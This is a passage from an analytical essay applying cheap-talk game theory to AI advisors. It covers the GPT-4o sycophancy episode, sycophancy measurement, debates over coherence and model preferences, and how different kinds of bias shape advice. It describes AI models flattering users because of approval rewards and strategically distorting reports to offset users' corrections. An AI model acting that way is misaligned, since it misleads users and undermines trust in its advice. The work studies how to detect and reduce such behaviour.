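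OpenAI published its explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, covering correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the approval model, this corresponds to an increase in w.

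OpenAI could not have reliably detected the problem with its pre-launch tests. Its trials on a small number of users compared versions by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These all measure approval, so a rise in w looks like an improvement. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and launched the model because the trial users had responded well.

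Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, but the company recognised the problem only after the release, from early usage and users' feedback. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. If a careful user had learned to correct for w = 0.25 and the update doubled w to 0.5, the usual correction would leave the user's estimate a third of the way from the truth to their expectation.

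The explanation is limited as evidence, because OpenAI called it an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. OpenAI also said that the model's memory of past conversations worsens sycophancy in some cases, though not broadly. This would fit the approval model, because the advisor can learn μ from memory before the user states it.

### Human advisors under the same pressure

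People who give advice also shift it towards the opinion of the person they are advising. In *Do we advise as one likes?*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran four studies with 346 participants. Each participant judged whether a property's true price was higher or lower than the one shown, and recommended how much to bet on that judgement. They did this first on their own and then again after seeing the opinion of a partner, who was a computer program. When the partner gave an opinion, it contradicted the participant's first judgement half of the time.

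Luo and colleagues measured how far the advice moved toward the partner's opinion, as a fraction of the distance between the adviser's first opinion and the partner's. This fraction is w in the approval model. It was above 0 in most trials and often above one half. In some trials it was above 1, meaning the advice went past the partner's opinion. It was also larger when the partner had picked the opposite side, by 0.13 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, so w was not constant for people either.

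Moving towards somebody's opinion can be sensible, because the opinion may contain information. Luo and colleagues therefore looked at cases where the partner was wrong. In the first study, which told advisers that their bonus depended on the partner's rating, a disagreement still multiplied the odds that advisers would change their judgement by about 3.9. In the second, which paid them for accuracy, the figure was about 2.3. The advisers in the second study then judged the same properties a third time, for either the same partner or a new one. Those with a new partner dropped more of the opinions they had adopted, which suggests that some of the agreement had been meant to please the old partner.

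In the third study the partner accepted or rejected each piece of advice. During one phase it accepted 70 percent of the advice that agreed with it and 30 percent of the advice that didn't, and in another phase it did the reverse. The odds that advisers agreed were only about 17 percent lower in the phase when the partner mostly accepted disagreement, and 67 of the 111 participants moved in that direction. A reinforcement learning model, in which acceptance works as a reward, fitted their choices best. In that model, advisers who had agreed with the partner learned quickly from acceptance and slowly from rejection, so feedback strengthened the habit of agreeing more than it weakened it. In the fourth study, where the partner rarely accepted advice, a model of learning from feedback again fitted best, but a simpler version without the asymmetry fitted almost as well.

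These advisers had their own opinions to give up and adjusted during the conversation. A released language model has finished its training and doesn't give up opinions or adjust in the same way. But the incentive to win approval is similar, and it pulled the advisers' advice away from their best judgement even when they were paid for accuracy.

### Measuring and reducing the weight

Developers can answer that sycophancy is a defect they can measure and train away like other defects. Measuring it is fairly straightforward. Sharma and colleagues asked the same question with different stated beliefs and compared the answers. It is harder to decide how much of the change in the answers is a fault, because a model that is unsure should give some weight to a knowledgeable user. Shapira and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only agreement with false beliefs, which limits the test to questions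 with known answers.

The evidence that training can reduce sycophancy is more mixed. Sharma and colleagues took a model that they had instructed to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception and kept the one that a judge scored highest. When the judge was the Claude 2 preference model, about 75 percent of the chosen answers to the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, about 25 percent were, presumably because none of the sampled answers in those cases was truthful. A better judge therefore removed most of the sycophancy, though no ideal judge exists for questions whose answers nobody knows. Putting a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation that the preference model scored also helped somewhat.

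Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with the user. They derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising during training and otherwise changes the model as little as possible. In the earlier example, with its 56 percent preference for agreement, the penalty is 0.24 and the share of agreeing answers stays at 20 percent. Sharma and colleagues found that some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, and this penalty would not remove it. A developer could set a larger penalty, but the model might then dispute users' true beliefs.

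OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavioural failures as grounds for stopping a launch. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That still rewards advice for the user's approval, measured later, rather than for how the user's decision turned out.

Partially reducing w helps the user more than partially reducing a fixed bias, because once w is below 1, any further cut helps without first having to cross a threshold. For a user who takes every report at face value, cutting w from 0.5 to 0.25 removes three quarters of the remaining loss.

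## Whether a trained model has preferences over outcomes

An approval reward can produce a habit of writing certain reports, whereas the bias b is a preference about what the receiver does. The usual argument that training gives models preferences of this kind has four premises:

1. Training selects behaviour that earns reward.
2. One can describe this behaviour as maximising something.
3. That something ranks the receiver's actions.
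4. The ranking is stable.

If all four hold, the model has an ideal action in every state, and so a bias in the theory's sense.

### Reward and goals

The first premise is close to a definition of reinforcement learning. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the common further inference that the trained model wants a high score. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's routines for recognising rubbish and picking it up. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if such thoughts were already guiding the robot.

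Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing a model that seeks it, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at genetic fitness. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours agents that head for red objects and agents that seek reward.

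Turner accepts that reward can become a goal, and he expects capable agents to care about it a little. He says he has not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model, which is the case that matters for AI advisors. That case may be less favourable to his view, because a pretrained model has learned from text what raters are and what they like. Unlike in a rubbish-collecting robot, reinforcement learning could then strengthen computations about pleasing raters that the model already has.

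Cheap talk theory doesn't require the sender's goal to be reward. A sender that wants the user to buy insurance has a bias whatever its training rewarded. But if Turner is right, nobody can work out b from the reward alone. Suppose that in every training question the state is 0.30 and raters give the highest score to a report of 0.40. Three models could earn identical rewards if the first learned to add 0.10 to the state, the second to report 0.40 every time, and the third to move a third of the way from the state towards 0.60. In state 0.70 they would report 0.80, 0.40 and 0.67, so the first would overstate and the other two would understate. This is a small example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model competently pursues a goal in new situations that only coincided with the intended one during training. More varied training questions would separate these three rules, but a large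 model can learn many others.

### The dispute over coherence

The second premise is true of any behaviour, because any system maximises a payoff that assigns 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. For example, a model that always reports θ + 0.2 maximises −(m − θ − 0.2)², but this formula only restates the rule. The premise becomes useful if there is some reason to expect that a ranking of outcomes would predict the model's new choices.

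AI safety researchers have often given such a reason, known as a coherence argument. They argue that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy, which leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Sufficiently advanced agents will avoid such strategies, they argue, and so will behave as if they had utility functions.

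Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems that people cite for the claim that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, and concluded that none of them establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, states that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it does not concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes two of those axioms.

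Thornley's main target is the axiom of completeness, which says that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. He imagines an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The agent may prefer neither, even after someone adds a dollar to the egg. An indifferent agent would then prefer the egg with the dollar, so this agent must instead have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

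The standard argument against such gaps is that they cost the agent money. The agent might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Given transitive preferences and enough foresight, this policy never makes it act against its preferences.

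For cheap talk, completeness matters more than the axioms about gambles, because a sender that knows how the receiver will respond to each message faces no gamble and only needs to rank actions. An advisor with a preferential gap can behave very differently from one with a bias. Suppose it cares about accuracy, for which the best action is θ, and about sales, for which the best action is θ + 0.2. It prefers one action to another only if the first is at least as close to both targets and closer to one of them. If the user believes every report, honesty leads to the action θ, and any lie moves the action away from θ, which makes it less accurate. The advisor therefore never prefers to lie, so full revelation is possible, which it never is with a fixed b above zero. However, these preferences don't guarantee honesty, because they also give the advisor no reason to avoid overstating by up to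 0.2.

Some defenders of coherence arguments reply that Thornley defines a coherence theorem too narrowly. They say it is enough to prove that an agent which avoids a particular kind of mistake must be consistent in a particular way, and that real theorems do this. Others find completeness reasonable and ask for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system that violates it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, had already defended the weaker claim that coherence considerations push agents towards having goals. Such a push might eventually give advisors a stable b, but we can't infer from it how far current models have moved in that direction.

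A valid theorem may still assume the preferences over outcomes that an advisor's bias requires. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers an agent whose every action leads to one known next state and whose values are over the state at a final time. Such values already rank outcomes, so the theorem assumes the third premise.

### Do the preferences concern outcomes?

Ratings of text alone can't distinguish a model that prefers that users buy insurance from one that has only learned to write like a salesperson, and the second is the simpler explanation. But developers also reward models for results, such as code that passes its tests, and a model that learns to pursue results in that training might also pursue them when it gives advice.

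*Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the success metric that guides an agent's learning from the target state the agent pursues when it acts. After training ends, the model acts but no longer learns, so the third premise requires it to have a target state and not just a history of rewards.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for preferences over outcomes. They gave each model pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. They then assigned each outcome an average utility and a spread, so that the model would usually choose the outcome with the higher average, and would do so more reliably the wider the gap. A model's preferences are coherent in this sense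 if one set of utilities predicts its choices well.

The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

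These results are good evidence that models don't answer such questions at random. They are less direct evidence of a bias, because Mazeika and colleagues asked about states of the world, not about what a user should do on the model's advice. A model could rank outcomes consistently when asked and still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highly.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models and could predict 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then gave the same models writing tasks, including essays, grant abstracts and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. The models ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred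 the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models weren't already doing their best, since judges preferred their work 77 percent of the time when the prompt included a plain appeal for effort. Offers to fund something harmful made the work worse. The models may have given no weight to promises from an imaginary sponsor, but the harmful offers had an effect in the same format. Most likely, a model's answers about outcomes and its effort on a task come from different habits, and the answers don't drive the effort.

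*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gives some support to the view that trained models have preferences over outcomes. The researchers had language models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good, and fitted a utility function to their choices together with parameters for short-sightedness, repetition and random error. When fitted to one game, this decision model had some ability to predict play in the others, whereas preferences measured with standard questionnaires did not consistently predict play. However, each player had received a persona describing what it should value, so the results don't show what training alone would have made it value.

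### Is the ranking stable?

Forcing a model to choose between two options can make it appear to have a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports on 24 language models that could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". When asked directly about their preferences, they gave one of these neutral answers 48 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. "Depends" is often a sensible answer to a moral question, and it is also what one would expect from an agent with a preferential gap. A researcher who allows only "A" or "B" will record a strict ranking in either case.

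Survey questions have a similar weakness. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) concluded that surveys used to match models to human cultures have significant limitations. They questioned the assumptions that a match comes from the model rather than the survey's design, that a match on a few issues predicts a match on others, and that prompts can reliably steer a model towards a particular culture.

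Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models respond sensibly when an outcome gets better or worse. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After checking the order of the versions, they kept 100 of these sets and compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers an outcome to a statement should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same statement, so the share of comparisons a version wins should never fall as the versions improve.

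On average, 59.5 percent of the sequences passed. The models nearly always identified the better version when they compared two versions directly, so they could identify the order, but their choices often did not follow it when a third option was involved. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found. GPT-5.4 passed 41 percent of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 54 percent. Letting the models reason first raised these figures to 59 and 74 percent. Without reasoning, models averaged 68 percent on questions about life and species and 38 percent on personal freedom.

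The test is strict, because a single small dip in six steps counts as a failure. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would mean that about 92 percent of individual steps went the right way. The test can also be too lenient, since a model also passes if it chooses every version equally often. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80 percent, but its win rates barely rose with desirability. Ajayi and colleagues also found a significant upward trend in 77 percent of comparisons, and a version's desirability usually helped predict held-out choices. These results suggest that models have general leanings but no precise ranking. A fixed b requires a precise ranking, at least near the cutoffs, where a sender chooses a message by comparing two similar actions.

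### Systematic and random errors

Even if a model has no stable preferences, its errors could be systematic enough for users to allow for them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is systematic by asking the same question at least 30 times and splitting the error in two:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias here has its statistical meaning, how far the average answer is from the right one, and isn't a preference like b. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around their average. A model that always overstates by 0.1 and a model that overstates or understates by 0.1 at random both have an average squared error of 0.01. A user can subtract the first model's error but can't correct the second's in a single answer.

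The tests covered science questions, general knowledge, software repair and safety questions, with models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Within one family of models, the larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

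Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced models working on hard tasks will probably fail inconsistently rather than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. This conclusion applies less clearly to advisors trained on approval, because most of the tests had known right answers and the researchers believe the training objectives behind them were sound. They expect systematic error to dominate if the objective itself is wrong, because capable models will learn it well. An approval reward is wrong in this way, since it rewards agreeing with users who are mistaken.

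### An as-if bias

Economists treat b as only a summary of behaviour. On that view, a language model's as-if bias is the b that best fits its observed reports. If users take reports at face value, a sender with bias b reports θ + b, so the least-squares estimate of b is the average of m − θ.

Any estimate of a sender's bias b depends on how the sender expects users to react. A sender that expects users to subtract d from every report will report θ + b + d. Suppose a model overstates by 0.2 on average. It might have b = 0.2 and expect users to believe it, b = 0.1 and expect them to subtract 0.1, or b = 0 and expect them to subtract 0.2. We can infer only the sum of b and d from its reports. Abels and colleagues describe the same difficulty in games, where a player's choices reflect both what it wants and what it expects of others.

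Choices between actions avoid the problem. Suppose that in state 0.30 a model can bring about an action of 0.40 or 0.60 and picks 0.60. Its ideal action must be above 0.50, so b is above 0.20. Suppose also that in state 0.50 it can bring about 0.50 or 0.70 and picks 0.50. Its ideal action must then be below 0.60, so b is below 0.10, and no fixed b fits both choices.

A model can fail in a more basic way by choosing the higher of two actions in one state and the lower of the same two in a higher state. With any fixed b, the sender's ideal action rises with the state, so this should never happen. Testing for it resembles Ajayi and colleagues' ladders, with θ in place of desirability. A model that often failed this test would have neither a fixed b nor a state-dependent bias that still let the ideal action rise with the state.

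One inconsistent pair could be a slip, so a tester needs many choices and should estimate an error rate along with b. Any b will fit if the error rate is high enough, so the tester should also check whether the fitted b predicts new choices better than b = 0 does. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether any set of stable dollar values could reproduce the average numerical judgments that a language model makes on a person's behalf. Because each item can take any value, a failure can't be blamed on a badly chosen formula. A tester could do the same for b by letting the ideal action be any rising function of the state.

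None of these tests works if the prompt gives the model a payoff, as in the experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, because the model's choices then show how it acts on an assigned bias, not what bias training gave it.

### A frozen policy and a strategist

Two advisors can have the same as-if bias and differ greatly in how much they tell the user. Suppose that an advisor is a frozen policy, a trained model whose way of reporting doesn't change between training rounds, and that it always reports

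m = min(1, θ + 0.2)

The state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the user knows the rule. If the report is below 1, the user can subtract 0.2 to find the exact state. A report of 1 could come from any state from 0.8 to 1, so the user picks the midpoint, 0.9. Within that range the average squared error is 0.2²/12, and the state falls there with probability 0.2. The user's average loss is therefore 0.2³/12, or about 0.0007.

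If a strategic sender with a bias of 0.2 replaces the frozen policy, the user's loss in the best equilibrium is 0.061, about ninety times as large.

| Advisor | How the user responds | User's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy, overstates by 0.2 | Knows the rule and corrects for it | 0.0007 |
| Frozen policy, overstates by 0.2 | Takes every report at face value | 0.035 |
| Strategic sender, b = 0.2 | Best equilibrium | 0.061 |
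| None | Always chooses 1/2 | 0.083 |

The user loses more to the strategic sender than to the frozen policy because only the strategic sender offsets the user's corrections. Even a user who takes the frozen policy's messages at face value loses less than a fully informed user facing the strategic sender.

When a frozen policy overstates by c, a user who knows the rule has a loss of c³/12. At c = 0.25 this is 0.0013, whereas a strategic sender with b = 0.25 conveys no information. So a systematic distortion need not destroy information, though some do, such as a rule that gives the same report in every state. Random errors can increase this user's loss more than the overstatement does. If the reports also varied by a standard deviation of 0.1, the loss would rise to nearly 0.01, and averaging ten independent answers would reduce it to about 0.001.

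A user or tester can tell which kind of advisor a model is by announcing a correction to its answers. Suppose the state is 0.30 and, in separate conversations, they tell the model that they will subtract 0, 0.1 or 0.2 from its answer. The frozen policy reports 0.50 each time. A strategic sender with b = 0.2 reports 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. An advisor that wants the user to reach the true state reports 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50.

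Checking whether a model offsets the user's correction directly tests the third premise, because only a sender that cares about the resulting action has a reason to do so. If the model does offset it, its report when the user subtracts nothing gives b. A model with fixed weights can pass this test, because its fixed way of responding may take account of what the user says. A model that fails could still start to offset users' corrections if developers retrained it on users' reactions.

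## Bias that changes with the state and the context

A tester who estimates b from a model's choices may find a different value in every state. The interval result still holds if the sender always wants a higher action than the receiver does. It changes if the sender wants a higher action in some states and a lower one in others, because the two then usually agree in some state. A financial adviser might want clients to buy too much on good news and sell too much on bad news, but agree with them when there is no news.

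### A sender that exaggerates

Let θ be equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, with 0 as the ordinary state of affairs. The receiver's ideal action is still θ, and the sender's is kθ:

Receiver: −(a − θ)²

Sender: −(a − kθ)²

The bias is (k − 1)θ, which is zero in state 0 and grows in proportion to the distance from it. The sender wants more extreme actions than the receiver does if k is above 1 (an outward bias) and more moderate ones if k is below 1 (an inward bias).

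As before, a sender at a cutoff must be indifferent between the midpoints of the two neighbouring ranges, so its ideal action lies halfway between them:

kθᵢ = ½ [(θᵢ₋₁ + θᵢ)/2 + (θᵢ + θᵢ₊₁)/2]

Rearranging gives

θᵢ₊₁ − (4k − 2)θᵢ + θᵢ₋₁ = 0

At k = 1.25 the middle coefficient is 3. Cutoffs of the form θᵢ = xⁱ solve the equation if x² − 3x + 1 = 0, which gives x = 0.382 or its reciprocal, 2.618. Taking x = 0.382 gives positive cutoffs of 0.382, 0.146, 0.056 and so on, and the negative cutoffs mirror them. There is no smallest positive cutoff, so this equilibrium has infinitely many intervals, and their lengths shrink towards zero near state 0. The receiver responds to the most extreme positive message with 0.691 and to the next with 0.264. A sender in state 0.382 wants 0.477, which is halfway between these responses.

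The lengths of the intervals shrink by the same factor each time, so their cubes form a geometric series:

Receiver's loss = (1 − x)³ / (12(1 − x³)) = (k − 1) / (3(4k − 1))

At k = 1.25 this is 1/48, or about 0.021. Without advice the loss on this scale is 1/3.

A constant bias b allows only a limited number of intervals because each must be 4b longer than the last, and they soon run out of room. With the state-dependent bias, each must be longer than the last by 4(k − 1)θᵢ, which approaches zero as θᵢ does. At k = 1.25, the average size of this bias is 0.125. A constant bias of 0.125 on the same scale gives three intervals and a loss of 0.079, nearly four times the loss under the state-dependent bias. This advantage doesn't depend on an infinite vocabulary, since an equilibrium with six messages already reduces the loss to 0.022.

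The slope model is central to a well-known theory of communication within companies, from *When does coordination require centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008). The theory considers a company with two divisions, whose managers report local conditions to headquarters. Each division loses profit if its decision doesn't suit its own conditions or doesn't match the other division's decision. Headquarters values the two divisions equally, so it gives coordination more weight than either manager would like and reacts too little to each manager's news. Managers therefore exaggerate both good and bad conditions. For example, if a manager puts three quarters of the weight on their own division and coordination matters three quarters as much as local fit, the manager wants headquarters to believe 1.25θ when conditions are θ. Alonso and colleagues find that even as the conflict grows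 without limit, managers still reveal whether conditions are above or below normal, which leaves only a quarter of the original uncertainty, whereas a large enough constant bias leaves all of it.

The result doesn't require the bias to be linear in the state. Gordon (2011), *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, calls a bias outward if the sender's ideal action is at least as extreme as the receiver's at both ends of the range of states. A theorem Gordon proved in 2010 shows that, with an outward bias, some equilibrium exists for every number of messages. The state in which the sender and receiver agree must be one that can occur. *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026) applies the theorem to a bias that changes linearly with the state, and finds that the number of messages is unlimited if the state of agreement is within the range and limited if it is outside. For example,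 with k = 1.25 and states from 0.1 to 1, at most three messages are possible.

### A sender that plays things down

When k is 0.8, the equation for the cutoffs no longer has real solutions of the form xⁱ. Its solutions follow a sine wave that advances by an angle φ at each step, where cos φ = 2k − 1 = 0.6 and φ is about 53 degrees. The cutoffs must keep rising from −1 to 1, but a sine wave rises for only half a turn before it falls. This requires (N − 1)φ to be below 180 degrees, so there are at most four intervals.

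The four-interval equilibrium has cutoffs at −0.833, 0 and 0.833 and a loss of 0.049. The three-interval equilibrium has cutoffs at −0.455 and 0.455 and a loss of 0.045, so the receiver does better with fewer messages. This never happens with a constant bias and equally likely states. The four-interval equilibrium does worse because its two middle intervals are each 0.83 wide, and the other two are narrow intervals at the ends.

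Gordon also gives a reason to expect three messages. In games with an inward bias that is symmetric around the central state, players who start close to an equilibrium and repeatedly choose best responses to each other's last move return to it only if it has one message fewer than the maximum. At k = 0.8, if all three cutoffs of the four-interval equilibrium start slightly too high, their error grows by about 7 percent a round until the sender stops using the top message. In the three-interval equilibrium, the same error dies away.

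Reducing an inward bias can also make advice worse. Suppose a developer halves the bias in positive states only, so that the sender's ideal action is 0.9θ when θ is positive and still 0.8θ when θ is negative. The best equilibrium then has cutoffs at −0.652 and 0.217, and the receiver's loss rises from 0.045 to 0.049. Removing the bias in positive states completely raises the loss further, to 0.053.

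This happens because the two halves of an inward bias offset each other's effect on the ranges. In negative states the sender is biased upwards, so the ranges have to widen as the state rises towards 0. In positive states it is biased downwards, so they can narrow again. With less downward bias they narrow more slowly. The top range grows from 0.545 to 0.783, so the sender is vaguer about the states in which the developer improved it.

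Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, proves a general version for small biases. His example is a central banker who wants investors to react more calmly than they would if they knew everything. Replacing this banker with one who is just as worried about low states but more relaxed about high ones can leave everybody worse off. Reducing an outward bias over any part of the range of states improves communication, and so does reducing any bias by the same factor in every state.

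A developer might remove a model's bias in one half of the range first, for example by training it not to understate serious symptoms while it still overstates trivial ones. If the model were a strategic sender, the developer would do better to reduce both errors together. With a frozen policy, removing one error first does no harm, because users can correct for the bias in each part of the range separately.

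### Why the average misleads

The states in the following table run from −1 to 1. The last column shows what a user would lose by believing a frozen policy that reports the ideal action in the first column.

| Sender's ideal action | Average bias | Average size of bias | Messages in best equilibrium | Receiver's loss | Loss if a user believes a frozen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ + 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.079 | 0.016 |
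| 0.75θ | 0 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.052 | 0.021 |
| 1.25θ | 0 | 0.125 | Unlimited | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| θ + 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.064 | 0.010 |
| 0.8θ | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| 1.2θ | 0 | 0.1 | Unlimited | 0.018 | 0.013 |

Averaging the bias over all states would make four of these six senders appear unbiased. Averaging the size of the bias avoids that mistake but still predicts the same loss for senders whose losses differ by a factor of nearly four.

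The loss depends on how the bias accumulates across states. Dilmé shows that if the bias is small and all states are equally likely, the squared width of the range containing a given state is about eight times the total bias between that state and the one the sender reports most precisely. A constant bias accumulates from the bottom of the scale to the top. An outward bias accumulates from the centre, where it is zero, over only half that distance in each direction. An inward bias accumulates from both ends, so its total peaks in the middle. For small biases of equal average size, this rule puts the losses from outward, inward and constant bias in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3.

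A user who takes a frozen policy's messages at face value loses the average of the squared bias, regardless of the bias's direction. For this user, the two sloped biases are equally harmful and both are worse than the constant bias, so the ranking of the senders changes. A tester therefore needs to know how users respond to the model, as well as its bias, to judge how harmful that bias is.

Kawamura, whom Dilmé cites, makes a similar point about overconfident and underconfident senders. An adviser that trusts its information too much wants its clients to react too strongly, and one that trusts it too little wants them to react too weakly. Language models could err in either direction. Training on approval also produces reports with a slope below one, but the model's objective then depends on its words and not on the user's action, so the limits on the number of intervals don't apply.

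### Senders that barely respond to the state

If k is small, the sender wants roughly the same action whatever the state. Let V be the variance of the receiver's actions, which is 0 if the advice conveys nothing and 1/3 if it conveys everything. The two losses are

Receiver: 1/3 − V

Sender: k²/3 − (2k − 1)V

The receiver always gains from a larger V, but the sender gains only if k is above 1/2. This conflict doesn't arise under a constant bias, where the two parties always rank equilibria in the same way, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) points out. At k = 0.4, the receiver's best equilibrium has two messages, one for positive states and one for negative states, and the receiver responds with 1/2 or −1/2. Compared with no communication, the receiver's loss falls from 0.333 to 0.083, but the sender's rises from 0.053 to 0.103 because it wants a milder reaction. Before learning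 the state, the sender would therefore prefer no communication.

Melumad and Shibano (1991) found this pattern in a more general form in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*. When the two parties disagree enough, communication helps the decision maker and harms the informed party. They suggest this may explain why parties sometimes try to avoid talking before a decision, and why the law limits what some decision makers may ask.

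At k = 0 the sender wants the action 0 in every state, like an official whose only concern is to keep people calm. The two-message equilibrium still exists, but only because 1/2 and −1/2 are equally far from 0, which leaves the sender indifferent between the messages. If k is even slightly negative, a sender in a positive state prefers the negative action. No equilibrium then conveys any information, because the sender would induce higher actions in lower states, while the receiver takes higher actions only when it believes the state is higher.

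Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, reach the same conclusion in a model with two states, where the sender first publicly chooses how much to learn. They define a party's marginal incentive for an action as the difference in its payoff from that action between one state and the other. If the sender's marginal incentives rank the actions in the opposite order to the receiver's, the sender can convey nothing, even if both parties rank the actions identically in one of the states. Similarly, in the slope model, both parties agree exactly in state 0 for every value of k, but the sender still can't convey anything if k is negative.

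A sender whose preferences don't depend on the state may also want the action to be as high as possible. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) describes an official with these preferences who advises a politician. In a single conversation, the only equilibria are uninformative, because if two messages led to different actions, the official would send the one that led to the higher action, whatever the state. A salesperson on commission has much the same incentive.

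Yet some senders of this kind can be informative. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) finds that such senders gain credibility by making the messages that serve them less informative. In one example, a think tank knows which of two reforms is good, and each is equally likely to be good. Its payoff is 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 for reform 1 and 0 for neither. The lawmaker passes a reform only if the chance that it is good is at least 3/4, and is undecided at exactly 3/4. If the lawmaker trusted every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2.

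In equilibrium the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. A recommendation of reform 2 is then right with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4. This leaves the lawmaker indifferent between passing it and not, and the lawmaker passes it half of the time. The think tank's average payoff from recommending reform 2 is therefore 1, the same as from recommending reform 1, which the lawmaker always passes, so it has no reason to favour either message. If it stayed silent, its payoff would be 0.

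Another of Lipnowski and Ravid's examples is closer to the slope model at k = 0. A broker earns a fee on every trade, whether the client buys or sells, so two pieces of advice that lead to trades of the same size are equally profitable for the broker. In the equilibrium that is best for both broker and client, the broker says only whether the client should hold more or less than a certain amount. That amount doesn't depend on the fee, so a lower fee saves the client money but doesn't improve the advice. In the 1982 model, by contrast, reducing the sender's bias does improve it.

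Many people consult an adviser about whether to do something, and in those cases only the direction of the disagreement determines whether communication is possible at all. *When Can Communication Be Informative?* (Kamada and Siththaranjan, 2024) shows that with two actions, the sender can be informative only if both parties prefer the first action in at least one state and the second in at least one other. If they agree in every state, an informative equilibrium always exists. If they disagree in some states, whether one exists depends on how much those states matter to the receiver. With more than two actions, this rule no longer holds, and communication can be informative even if the parties' preferences are completely opposed, although with only two states such communication doesn't help the receiver.

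### State and context

So far the bias has varied with something that only the sender knows. It may also vary with the context, meaning the wording of the prompt, the user, the language or the topic. The user often sees the context, so its effect on the advice depends on what the user knows.

If users know how the model leans in every context, each context is a separate cheap talk game. On the original scale from 0 to 1, the loss in each game is about b/3 up to b = 1/4 and stays at 0.083 beyond that. Averaging the size of the bias therefore works quite well across visible contexts if no bias exceeds 1/4, although it fails across states. For example, a model with a bias of 0.04 on one topic and 0.20 on another gives its users an average loss of 0.037, close to the 0.035 from a model with a bias of 0.12 on both. Averaging signed biases still fails. A model that leans up by 0.2 on health and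 down by 0.2 on business has an average bias of zero but a loss of 0.061 on each topic.

A user may instead see the context without knowing its effect. Suppose a frozen policy overstates by 0.1 on health and understates by 0.1 on business. A user who knows this can correct the reports almost perfectly. A user who sees the topic but knows only that the errors average zero can't tell which way to adjust. That user should leave every report alone and has a loss of about 0.01 on both topics.

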